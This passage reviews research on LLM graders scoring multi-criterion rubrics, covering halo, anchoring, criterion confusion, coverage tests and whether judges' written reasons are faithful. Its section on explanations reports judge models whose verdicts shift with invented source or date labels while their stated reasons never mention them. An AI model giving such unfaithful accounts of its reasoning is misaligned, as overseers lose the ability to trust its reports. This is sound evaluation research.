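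## How the score on one criterion affects the others

Estimates of a grader's implicit weights treat its criterion scores as separate judgments, but they may not be. If good prose raises the safety score along with the clarity score, a rubric with four criteria gives less information than it appears to, and the safety score, the only one that should have reflected the danger of an 8-gram dose, no longer does.

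### Three ways for criteria to mix

Suppose an LLM grader gives the polished paracetamol answer a 3 for safety instead of a 1. A general impression of the text as fluent and considerate may have raised every score a little, which is the halo effect Thorndike described.

Another possibility is *anchoring*, in which a number that the grader has just seen or written pulls the next one towards it. In whole-rubric judging, that number could be the 5 for clarity. The term comes from work on people by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts their experiment, in which participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

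The grader may also misinterpret what a criterion covers, an error called *criterion confusion*. If it treats a caring tone or advice to see a doctor as part of "safety", it raises the safety score for qualities that the rubric counts under other criteria.

Researchers often use "halo" for all of these, because each makes criterion scores agree more than they should. They leave different traces, however.

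| | Possible with a separate request per criterion? | Depends on the order of criteria? | Criteria affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | yes | no | potentially all |
| Anchoring on the grader's own scores | no | yes | those scored later |
| Criterion confusion | yes | no | those with similar meanings |

### Why an earlier score can influence a later one

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, or digits. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. When the model gives four scores in one reply, the probability of any particular set of scores is therefore

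P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | answer) = P(s₁ | answer) × P(s₂ | answer, s₁) × P(s₃ | answer, s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | answer, s₁, s₂, s₃)

With separate requests, the earlier scores drop out of the formula.

Suppose a model asked to score an answer only on safety assigns a 70% probability to a score of 1 and 30% to a score of 4, for an average of 1.9. If it had already given the answer a 5 for clarity in the same reply, it might assign 40% to the 1 and 60% to the 4, for an average of 2.8. The answer being graded is the same in both cases, and only the text before the safety score differs.

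Random variation in one score can affect later scores in the same way. If a 3 and a 5 for clarity are about equally likely, the software may pick either, and the later scores then build on that pick. The same answer could therefore get low scores throughout in one run and high scores throughout in another. Researchers can test for anchoring by grading one answer many times and checking whether the criterion scores rise and fall together from run to run. Differences in quality cannot cause that pattern, because the answer never changes. A general impression cannot cause it either, unless the model writes the impression down before the scores.

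A grader can sometimes reasonably use an earlier score to help decide a later one. For example, an answer with a low correctness score is more likely to be unsafe, so a grader that is unsure about safety can take the correctness score into account. This works on average but fails for answers that are good in one way and bad in another, which are the answers for which separate criteria are most useful.

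### Four scores in one reply

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports an early test of anchoring in LLM graders. The test used SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency and relevance. GPT-4 scored the four qualities in that order in a single reply. The correlation between coherence and consistency scores was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for the experts.

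The gap is less informative than it looks. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. GPT-4 gave low consistency scores far more often. The paper also does not specify whether the correlation was calculated from scores for individual summaries or from averages. If it was calculated from individual summaries, the coherence score accounted for 96% of the variation in the consistency score (0.979²), and GPT-4 was in effect giving the same score twice. If it was calculated from averages, the averaging could account for much of the 0.979, as with the 0.999 for style on Arena-Hard-Auto.

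A high correlation between scores on different criteria does not show that anchoring caused it, since a strong general impression would have the same result. Scoring each criterion in a separate request helps to distinguish the two causes. Stureborg and colleagues compared the scores GPT-4 gave when it judged each of four criteria alone with those it gave when it judged all four together. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of scores averaged 0.51, compared with 0.59 between repeated samples from one unchanged prompt. Asking for all four scores at once therefore changed GPT-4's ratings only somewhat more than repeating the same prompt did.

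A second experiment moved coherence to different places in GPT-3.5's reply and measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's tau.

| Position of coherence among the four scores | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

This is consistent with anchoring, because a coherence score given first has no earlier score to influence it. But tau is only 0.032 lower when coherence is scored last instead of first, it is lowest when coherence is scored third, and the paper gives no margins of error. Tau also cannot detect anchoring that moves every score by the same amount.

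Both models are now old, but order still matters in newer ones. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, rotating the criteria so that each appeared in every position equally often. Changing the order produced a statistically significant shift in the scores. A general impression alone would not explain this shift. It could come from anchoring, but also from a habit of scoring the last criterion more harshly, so the result does not show that later scores move towards earlier ones.

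### Showing the grader a random earlier score

Choosing the earlier score at random can rule out real quality as an explanation. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with eight models and 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the plain condition, the prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric. The anchored condition added an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a randomly generated "prior score" between 0 and 3.99, so an earlier attempt always appeared to have failed.

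| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies entirely below zero. Claude's average is the least certain of the large effects, with an interval from −1.14 to −0.25. The effect also varied with the type of text and was weakest for code reviews.

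If the effect came from the value of the prior score, a 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. In a closer test with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the value made almost no difference, though adding a prior score did lower the result. The average was 5.00 in the plain condition, 4.80 with only the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score added. On one of the summaries, each extra point of prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. So part of the effect is anchoring in the strict sense, and part may be a reaction to being told that the text has already failed once. A human marker might react in the same way, and the models had no information showing that the prior score was random.

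This is indirect evidence about rubrics. The prior score was an overall score that seemed to come from an earlier evaluation, whereas a model judging a whole rubric sees the scores it has just given on other criteria. The experiment also used only failing scores, so it does not show whether a 5 for clarity would raise a safety score. It does show that, in widely used models, a score in the context can change a later one by almost half a point or more, even when the work is the same.

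Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1's scores for that summary.

| Instructions | Plain condition | With prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard prior scores and revision notes | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect. Step-by-step analysis appears to increase it, but only because it raised the score in the plain condition and hardly changed the score when a prior score was present. The warning stopped the value of the prior score from affecting the result, but the presence of the note still lowered the score by nearly half a point.

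The warning worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance classes, and the researchers showed it a wrong earlier label. Under the original instructions, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong label. One summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to explain why the warning helped with the messages but not with the summary.

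### Damaging one quality at a time

When each criterion is scored in a separate request, the model cannot anchor on earlier criterion scores, so any remaining mixing must come from a general impression or from confusion between criteria. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied this case using planted faults. The underlying principle is that a verdict should change when, and only when, the quality being judged changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) develops this principle for LLM judges in general.

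Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers to write clear definitions of 11 criteria. They then had GPT-4 damage 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality. In one original summary, Josh cannot choose a tablet and Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. To introduce conflicting facts, GPT-4 rewrote the summary in equally good English so that Brian recommends Apple and warns against Samsung. Forty human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With the most detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

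GPT-3.5 scored the originals and the damaged versions, one criterion at a time. These are the average falls in score for four kinds of damage, with the targeted criterion in bold:

| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction of the source | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.16 |
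| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 3.41 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | **2.17** |

Conflicting facts lowered the grammar score three-quarters as much as the contradiction score, although the grammar was intact. Fluency also fell by 2.80 and simplicity by 2.54. The model seems to have scored from a general impression, marking the text down on every criterion once it found a serious error. A real correlation between the criteria cannot explain this, because the researchers changed the facts but not the writing.

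Invented details had a narrower effect. They lowered the score for contradicting the source by 1.18, even though a detail that the source never mentions doesn't contradict it. Coherence fell by only 0.22, so this looks more like confusion between two similar criteria. The simplicity score also fell by 1.10, but part of that drop may be fair because the extra details make the sentences longer and more complicated.

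Some damage barely changed the score for the criterion it targeted. Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by only 0.11. Measuring only unwanted changes would make the grader look good on these texts, because hardly any of its scores moved, even though it had ignored the fault. The results for GPT-4, which scored a fifth of the texts, also show why both measures are needed. It responded to targeted damage better than GPT-3.5 did, but its scores on unrelated criteria changed more, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both measures.

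Confusion about definitions does not seem to be the main problem. Hu and colleagues tested definitions at five levels of detail, from a bare term to a description of each score level. GPT-3.5's scores were much the same under all of them, though scores on different criteria were more alike when the definitions were short. Detail helped most with unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination", the criterion about invented content. The excessive reaction to grammar and contradiction persisted even when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that the model has a default way of judging text that it applies regardless of the rubric.

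The models improved slightly and inconsistently when told to judge only by the given criterion, to list relevant faults first, or to check whether their evaluation had kept to the criterion. One reason may be that they wrote an analysis before each score. In cases that the researchers read, GPT-3.5's analysis of one quality included remarks about others, and the score then depended on text containing those remarks. Scoring each criterion in a separate request removes the earlier scores from that text but doesn't prevent such remarks from influencing the score.

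### Telling a halo from real correlation

Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so scores on different criteria should correlate to some extent. It is hard to know how much, but scores from people offer one comparison. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) collected 210 answers to management consulting tasks from three AI research systems. Former consultants scored the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60.

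At least part of the correlation between criteria reflects real differences between answers. OpenAI's o3 research system received exactly seven zeros on each criterion, and only seven of its 70 answers had any zeros, so the same seven answers must have failed on everything. A few such failures can raise the correlation substantially without any halo effect. Suppose the scores on two criteria are unrelated in 90% of answers, each with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the other 10% of answers score zero on both. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, the variance of each criterion is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.36 ≈ 0.94, and the correlation is 0.36 / 0.94 ≈ 0.38.

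Thorndike objected that the correlations between his officers' ratings were too even as well as too high. The correlations between the consultants' ratings varied more. The strongest, as one would expect, was between accurate facts and correct calculations (0.74), and the weakest was between accurate facts and good formatting (0.45). But a single expert scored all five criteria for each answer, so these figures may also include a human halo effect. They are a reference point for LLM graders and do not measure how closely the qualities themselves are related.

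*Factor analysis* summarises such a pattern using a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. Each criterion has a *loading* on each factor, which can be read here as the correlation between the two. Feuer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard-Auto and found three factors, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity.

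| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 |
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 |

Correctness and style load almost equally on the quality factor. Multiplying their loadings factor by factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the analysis implies between them:

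0.809 × 0.805 + 0.574 × 0.332 + 0.103 × (−0.327) ≈ 0.81

The same calculation gives 0.90 for completeness and style. These figures are more reliable than the loadings, which depend on how the software orients the factors. They are higher than any of the consultants' correlations, even though correctness and style are as different in concept as accurate facts and good formatting. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o was comparing pairs of answers. When a strong chatbot's answer is paired with a weak one's, it may really be better in every respect.

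The table also contains evidence against an overwhelming halo effect. The implied correlation between conciseness and style is −0.29, but it would be positive if GPT-4o had given high marks on every criterion to any answer it preferred. Correctness also has a sizeable loading on a factor of its own, so its scores did not merely duplicate the style scores. Safety is nearly independent of the other criteria, but this is weak evidence against a halo effect if most of the benchmark's technical questions raise no safety issue, because the judge would then have no differences in safety to score.

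A fairer comparison would have people and models score the same work on the same criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) attempted this after measuring halo in 12 models that had graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored five competencies in one reply, without giving reasons. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a rater gives an essay unexpectedly high marks for both grammar and argument, both residuals are high. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between residuals.

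The correlations between the models' raw scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Allowing for quality in this way left residual correlations of 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26. Trained human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, so the models at first seemed at least as prone to halo as people. Sunkavalli then had the models score those same English essays and analyzed all the raters' scores in one statistical model.

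| | Human raters | Median LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Second set | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 |

The result reversed although the human scores had not changed, probably because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters' scores. If the only raters are two people who both score an essay highly, their shared opinion counts as its quality and leaves no residual. If 11 LLM graders who score it lower are included, the same opinion becomes a deviation that appears on every trait. The measure therefore depends on which other raters are included, and it can count a well-founded minority opinion as halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or trained people have the stronger halo.

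Comparing a model's scores when it grades the criteria together and separately requires no human standard. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate request, the median residual correlation between competency scores on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half of the excess correlation therefore came from scoring the criteria together, which is consistent with anchoring. The other half could come from a general impression of the essay, confusion between criteria or a real link that the statistical model missed.

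A model can agree closely with people on each criterion and still show a halo effect. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, had GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models score 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, on ten aspects such as complexity and logicality, with a separate request for each. They also asked for one overall score. In some cases, the overall score matched the human ranking on an aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. A grader that judged only general proficiency could therefore appear to judge logic well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports a similar problem with public test sets, where judges blind to the quality being tested still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

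Bannò and colleagues compared each student's score on each aspect with that student's own average, which removes general proficiency from the comparison. The models tended to be better than a single human rater at finding a student's relative weaknesses across several aspects, while the human raters were better at finding relative strengths. The models' assessments therefore partly reflected the specific aspects, not just a general impression. The human reference scores may also have had a halo effect, because the raters gave each essay an overall score before scoring the aspects.

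The careful reader's scores for the paracetamol answer are 2 for correctness, 4 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 1 for safety. Subtracting their average of 3, as before, gives −1, +1, +2 and −2. If a halo raises correctness to 4 and safety to 3, the average becomes 4 and the differences become 0, 0, +1 and −1. Safety is still the weakest point, but the scores no longer indicate that the answer got a fact wrong.

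## How well graders check each criterion, and what their written reasons show

An LLM grader might pass the polished paracetamol answer on safety for reasons other than a halo effect. It may not have compared 8 grams with a safe limit, or it may have read the criterion as asking only for some safety advice.

### How a grader misses a criterion

Suppose a rubric includes the criterion "states a daily maximum of no more than 4 grams", and the grader marks the 8-gram answer as "met". Three different faults can cause this error, and small edits to the answer can help tell them apart.

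| Fault | How the grader arrives at "met" | Edit that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It never looks for the dose | "Met" is its usual verdict on this criterion | Delete the dose. The verdict stays "met". |
| It misreads the requirement | It accepts any stated maximum | Delete the dose, and the verdict becomes "unmet". Put back any figure, however high, and it returns to "met". |
| It relies on a general impression | The answer reads like careful medical advice | Make the prose clumsy and leave the dose alone. The verdict becomes "unmet". |

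The grader's written reason is weaker evidence than these edits. The criterion is in the prompt, so a model can write "the dosage information is accurate and safe" without having found the dose. A reason that quotes the 8 grams shows that the model found the right sentence, but not that it compared that figure with 4 grams or based its verdict on the comparison.

In the Thai bar examination study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues reproduce Claude 4.6 Opus's justification for giving a 5.5 to the first of the three disputed essays. The model identified the missing section of the code as decisive but classed the reasoning as acceptable. Examiner A, who gave the essay a 1, made the same observation, while examiner B considered the section implicit in the answer. The model had clearly checked for the citation, and the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct for its absence.

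### Faults that nobody asked about

Graders can overlook serious omissions when no criterion covers them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted faults in security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. Three Claude 5.5 models judged the reports, with a full inventory of each system to check them against. Without a checklist, they passed 75% to 100% of the reports that left out one of the two main findings. With six yes-or-no checks written for each system, they caught every planted fault and still passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports.

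The models could evidently detect the omissions. Even on a general 1-to-5 scale that mentioned completeness, with a pass mark of 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed every report with a missing finding, though it also failed 44% of the correct ones. The author of the hand-written checks knew which faults to expect, an advantage that real rubrics lack. Another version of the rubric had an open-ended check for any other real weakness, and it caught all the omissions that the rubric's author had not anticipated. After a model revised the rubric and deleted that check as too vague, the share of these omissions caught fell to between 8% and 25%.

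A criterion can also be present but too general to direct the grader's attention. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three LLM judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. In a random pair with one of each, the faithful explanation would get the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure was 97% for one of the judges when the question was more concrete and asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved.

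### Accuracy on different criteria

In Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric experiments on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's 87% accuracy on the factual criterion hid a weakness in detecting errors. Gemini correctly passed 70 of the 72 accurate replies but caught only 17 of the 28 that contained a factual error, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

Exact agreement on the four graded criteria was only 38% to 58%, and most of the errors were ratings that were too high. Gemini gave 61 replies the top level for user satisfaction, compared with 19 in the reference labels. It also rated all 21 "moderately specific" replies as "very specific". The main problem seems to be a low standard for the top level rather than a failure to consider these criteria. The high rate of near misses suggests that Gemini could still tell poor replies from good ones.

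Response length had three unordered options: too brief, too verbose and just right. Gemini identified 14 of the 20 overly short replies (70%) but only 2 of the 14 overly long ones (14%), and labeled 11 of the overly long ones just right. A missing explanation may be easier to notice than an unnecessary one, or the model may favor long answers. The reference labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote the conversations and assigned the labels, and a second round of annotation on half of them agreed only moderately about length (kappa 0.51). Even so, this grader would give little help to a developer trying to discourage padding, despite its 81% overall accuracy on the criterion.

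The experiment on research reports compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each other, so it measures disagreement rather than error. Each judge gave 2,793 verdicts on the work of three research systems.

| Type of criterion | Verdicts per judge | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical requirements | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
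| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

It makes sense that judges disagree more about whether a report assesses a method's limitations than about whether it lists certain items. But Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, a criterion could fall into several groups, and the figure for enumeration criteria rests on four disagreements. Much of the disagreement also came from Claude grading more strictly than Gemini. In 452 of the 600 disputed verdicts, Claude marked the criterion as unmet and Gemini marked it as met.

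### High accuracy from always answering "met"

The chemistry experiment shows why accuracy on a single criterion can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash graded university students' exam answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria, and 81% of its 819 verdicts were correct. On one criterion, whether the student had said that elements combine to form compounds, its accuracy was 93.1% but kappa was zero, which means agreement was no better than expected by chance.

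These are the figures a grader would get by answering "met" for all 29 students when 27 of them deserved it:

observed agreement = 27/29 = 0.931

chance agreement = (27/29 × 29/29) + (2/29 × 0/29) = 0.931

kappa = (0.931 − 0.931) / (1 − 0.931) = 0

A grader that marked every answer "met" would have missed both students who left the point out. On a criterion about repulsion between electrons, Gemini had almost the same accuracy, 93.8%, but a kappa of 0.83, because it distinguished students who met the criterion from those who didn't. With only two failing students, the test can't show whether a grader with a kappa of zero was checking the answers, since one correct "unmet" would have raised its kappa considerably.

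The worst result came from a criterion that gave credit for partly explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. Gemini matched the human grader on 5 of 32 students (kappa −0.39, worse than chance), and Rao and Callison-Burch report that it gave credit where the human grader did not. The rubric's design may be responsible. A separate criterion, worth twice as many points, covered the full explanation, and the human grader probably chose one or the other. Gemini judged each criterion in a separate request, so nothing indicated that a full explanation should not also count as a partial one. The only other pair of criteria built this way had a similar problem, with 45% accuracy on the partial version.

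### Checking the work of AI agents

Finding the evidence is harder when the work is long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An earlier benchmark, RubricEval, covers short chats. RuVerBench contains 1,615 verdicts on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 on coding sessions, which average 49,400. For each test item, the grader decides whether the work meets one yes-or-no criterion.

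Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers then settled the disagreements. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria and multiplied by 100.

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
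| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Hardest categories for most models | logic, facts | tool use, project rules |

The best models were about as accurate as a single human annotator. If anything, this comparison favours the annotators, because their own labels went into the reference. The models did much better than Gemini 3 Flash did on the chatbot conversations, where it caught 61% of factual errors. But Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or needed outside information, and a real rubric would still include such criteria.

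The researchers read the errors of leading models and found two main patterns. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts a fragment of what the criterion requires. In *requirement expansion*, the judge demands something the criterion does not, such as particular wording. In both cases, the judge finds relevant evidence but misinterprets the requirement. The paper gives a simplified example in which a coding assistant has hidden instructions to protect secret keys and never mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The judge is asked whether the assistant avoided revealing its instructions, and it answers yes because the assistant did not reveal the key.

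GPT-5.4 was strict when it judged coding sessions, often turning optional conditions into requirements, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted incomplete reasoning. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding sessions, so criteria that every judge gets wrong can't explain most of the errors.

### What the written reasons leave out

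An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what determined the verdict. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can add an irrelevant influence and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the influence. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this in *The Silent Judge* with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels to the texts in each pair, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick the better text and briefly explain why.

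| Labels on the factual answers | First answer chosen by GPT-4o | First answer chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First new, second old | 72% | 58% |
| First old, second new | 42% | 42% |

For GPT-4o, swapping the dates changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 points. None of either model's explanations mentioned any of the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

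These explanations may well have described the answers accurately, but the chosen answer was just as clear and complete when the judge rejected it under the other label. The prompt's instructions to consider correctness and clarity, and to give the verdict before the reason, also encouraged this kind of explanation. The date of an answer can be somewhat relevant to a factual question, but a judge that relied on it for that reason should have mentioned it.

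A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), found two exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, the two models mentioned the dates 0% and 5% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift, 71 points on the stories, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. An older paper, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), also found that judges disclose only some of their biases. For example, they openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones.

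These judges all compared two texts without a detailed rubric. A narrow criterion such as the 4-gram limit leaves less room for a label to influence the verdict, so the effect could be smaller in rubric grading. Still, the experiments show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that nothing else influenced the verdict.

Reading the explanations can still expose some errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each explanation supports its verdict. To justify a "met", the explanation must support every part of the criterion, but one missing part is enough to justify an "unmet". *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a similar audit for comparisons, in which an explanation must give a specific difference between the answers rather than generic praise such as "more accurate". These audits would flag a grader that wrote "the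 answer gives 8 grams, twice the limit" and then marked the criterion as met. They would not flag the explanations in *The Silent Judge* if those were specific and matched the verdict.

### Making the grader quote its evidence

Some methods require the grader to collect evidence before it scores. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two paraphrases of the same summary. In the version with evidence, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted supporting passages. It then had to score from those notes alone, without changing them. The researchers showed each judge false labels for the summaries' sources, recorded its verdict, and then revealed the true labels.

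| Method | Unlabelled pairs that the judge called a tie | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | almost 0% | 76–85% |
| Reasoning by criterion | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Quoted and fixed evidence | 82–94% | 5–22% |

The ranges are across the five models. The right answer was a tie because the two summaries had the same content. Telling the judge to reason criterion by criterion helped it recognise ties but did not stop it from following the labels, so the improvement seems to have come from the fixed quotations. The paper gives no margins of error, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may be easier to sway than those developers now use as judges.

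This experiment measured resistance to an irrelevant label. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quotations also bring scores closer to human ones, using a system called RULERS. The system turns a rubric into a fixed checklist and splits the text being graded into numbered units, such as sentences. For each checklist item, the model decides whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the citations where it can. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

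The researchers then removed the evidence requirement and kept the rest. The table shows the quadratic-weighted kappa between GPT-4o mini's scores and human scores, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Task | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.683 ± 0.041 |
| Summaries | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |
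| Sentences written from data | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |

Agreement fell on all four tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, and each drop is small compared with its margin of error. Quotations may improve scores slightly, but their clearer benefit is that they let a person check a verdict without rereading the whole text.

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the answer, but not that it justifies the verdict. A grader could correctly quote "the daily maximum is 8 grams" and still mark the criterion as met. Omissions are harder to check because there is nothing to quote. If the paracetamol answer had given no daily limit, a grader could only report that it had found none, and checking this would require reading the whole answer.

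### Measuring grader coverage directly

None of these studies measures grader coverage, the share of a rubric's criteria that a grader checks against the work. Accuracy is not a substitute, because a grader can be right without checking, as in the chemistry example. RULERS tracks the share of citations that pass its checks, but this doesn't measure what the grader took into account.

The closest attempt is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took one physician-written criterion from each of 500 medical conversations and had a model write one reply that met it and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. When the researchers instead kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of replies and 32.2% for another.

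These numbers probably make the judge look worse than it was. Another small model wrote the replies and the reversed criteria, and some of these may not have had the intended meaning. The judge is also far weaker than current models. Because the researchers tested only one criterion per conversation, they could not check whether the verdicts on other criteria stayed the same.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested judges with edits that made scientific claims overreach their evidence, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". People confirmed that each of these edits mattered. The seven judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit affected only the style, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit affected the claim. They noticed claims that covered too many cases more often than claims that were too confident. The study had only one criterion, so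 it measures how sensitive the judges were to overclaiming, not how much of a rubric they covered.

A direct test would start with an answer that meets every criterion and remove the evidence for one criterion at a time. Suppose a corrected paracetamol answer gives a 4-gram daily maximum and a four-hour interval between doses, warns about cold remedies, and says when to see a doctor. The rubric has one yes-or-no criterion for each. A grader might produce these verdicts:

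| Removed from the answer | Maximum | Interval | Cold remedies | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | met | met | met | met |
| Daily maximum | **unmet** | met | met | met |
| Interval | met | **met** | met | met |
| Cold remedies | met | met | **unmet** | met |
| Doctor | met | met | unmet | **unmet** |

The verdicts in bold should all be "unmet". Three of the four are, so the measured coverage is 75%. The grader still marked the interval criterion "met" after the interval was deleted. The other 12 verdicts on the edited answers should all have stayed "met", but one changed. When the advice about doctors was removed, the grader also marked the warning about cold remedies "unmet", although that warning was still there. This second count is needed because a grader that marked every criterion "unmet" after any deletion would appear to have perfect coverage.

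The researchers would need people to confirm that each edit removed all the evidence for one criterion and none for the others. They would also need to have the grader score every version several times, to separate the effect of the edit from random variation, and to include harmless deletions of similar length. Replacing 4 grams with 8 would show whether the grader compares the dose with the limit or only checks that a number is present. The method works best for criteria about specific content. Researchers can't remove clarity by deleting one sentence, so to test it they would have to rewrite the whole answer while keeping the facts the same.

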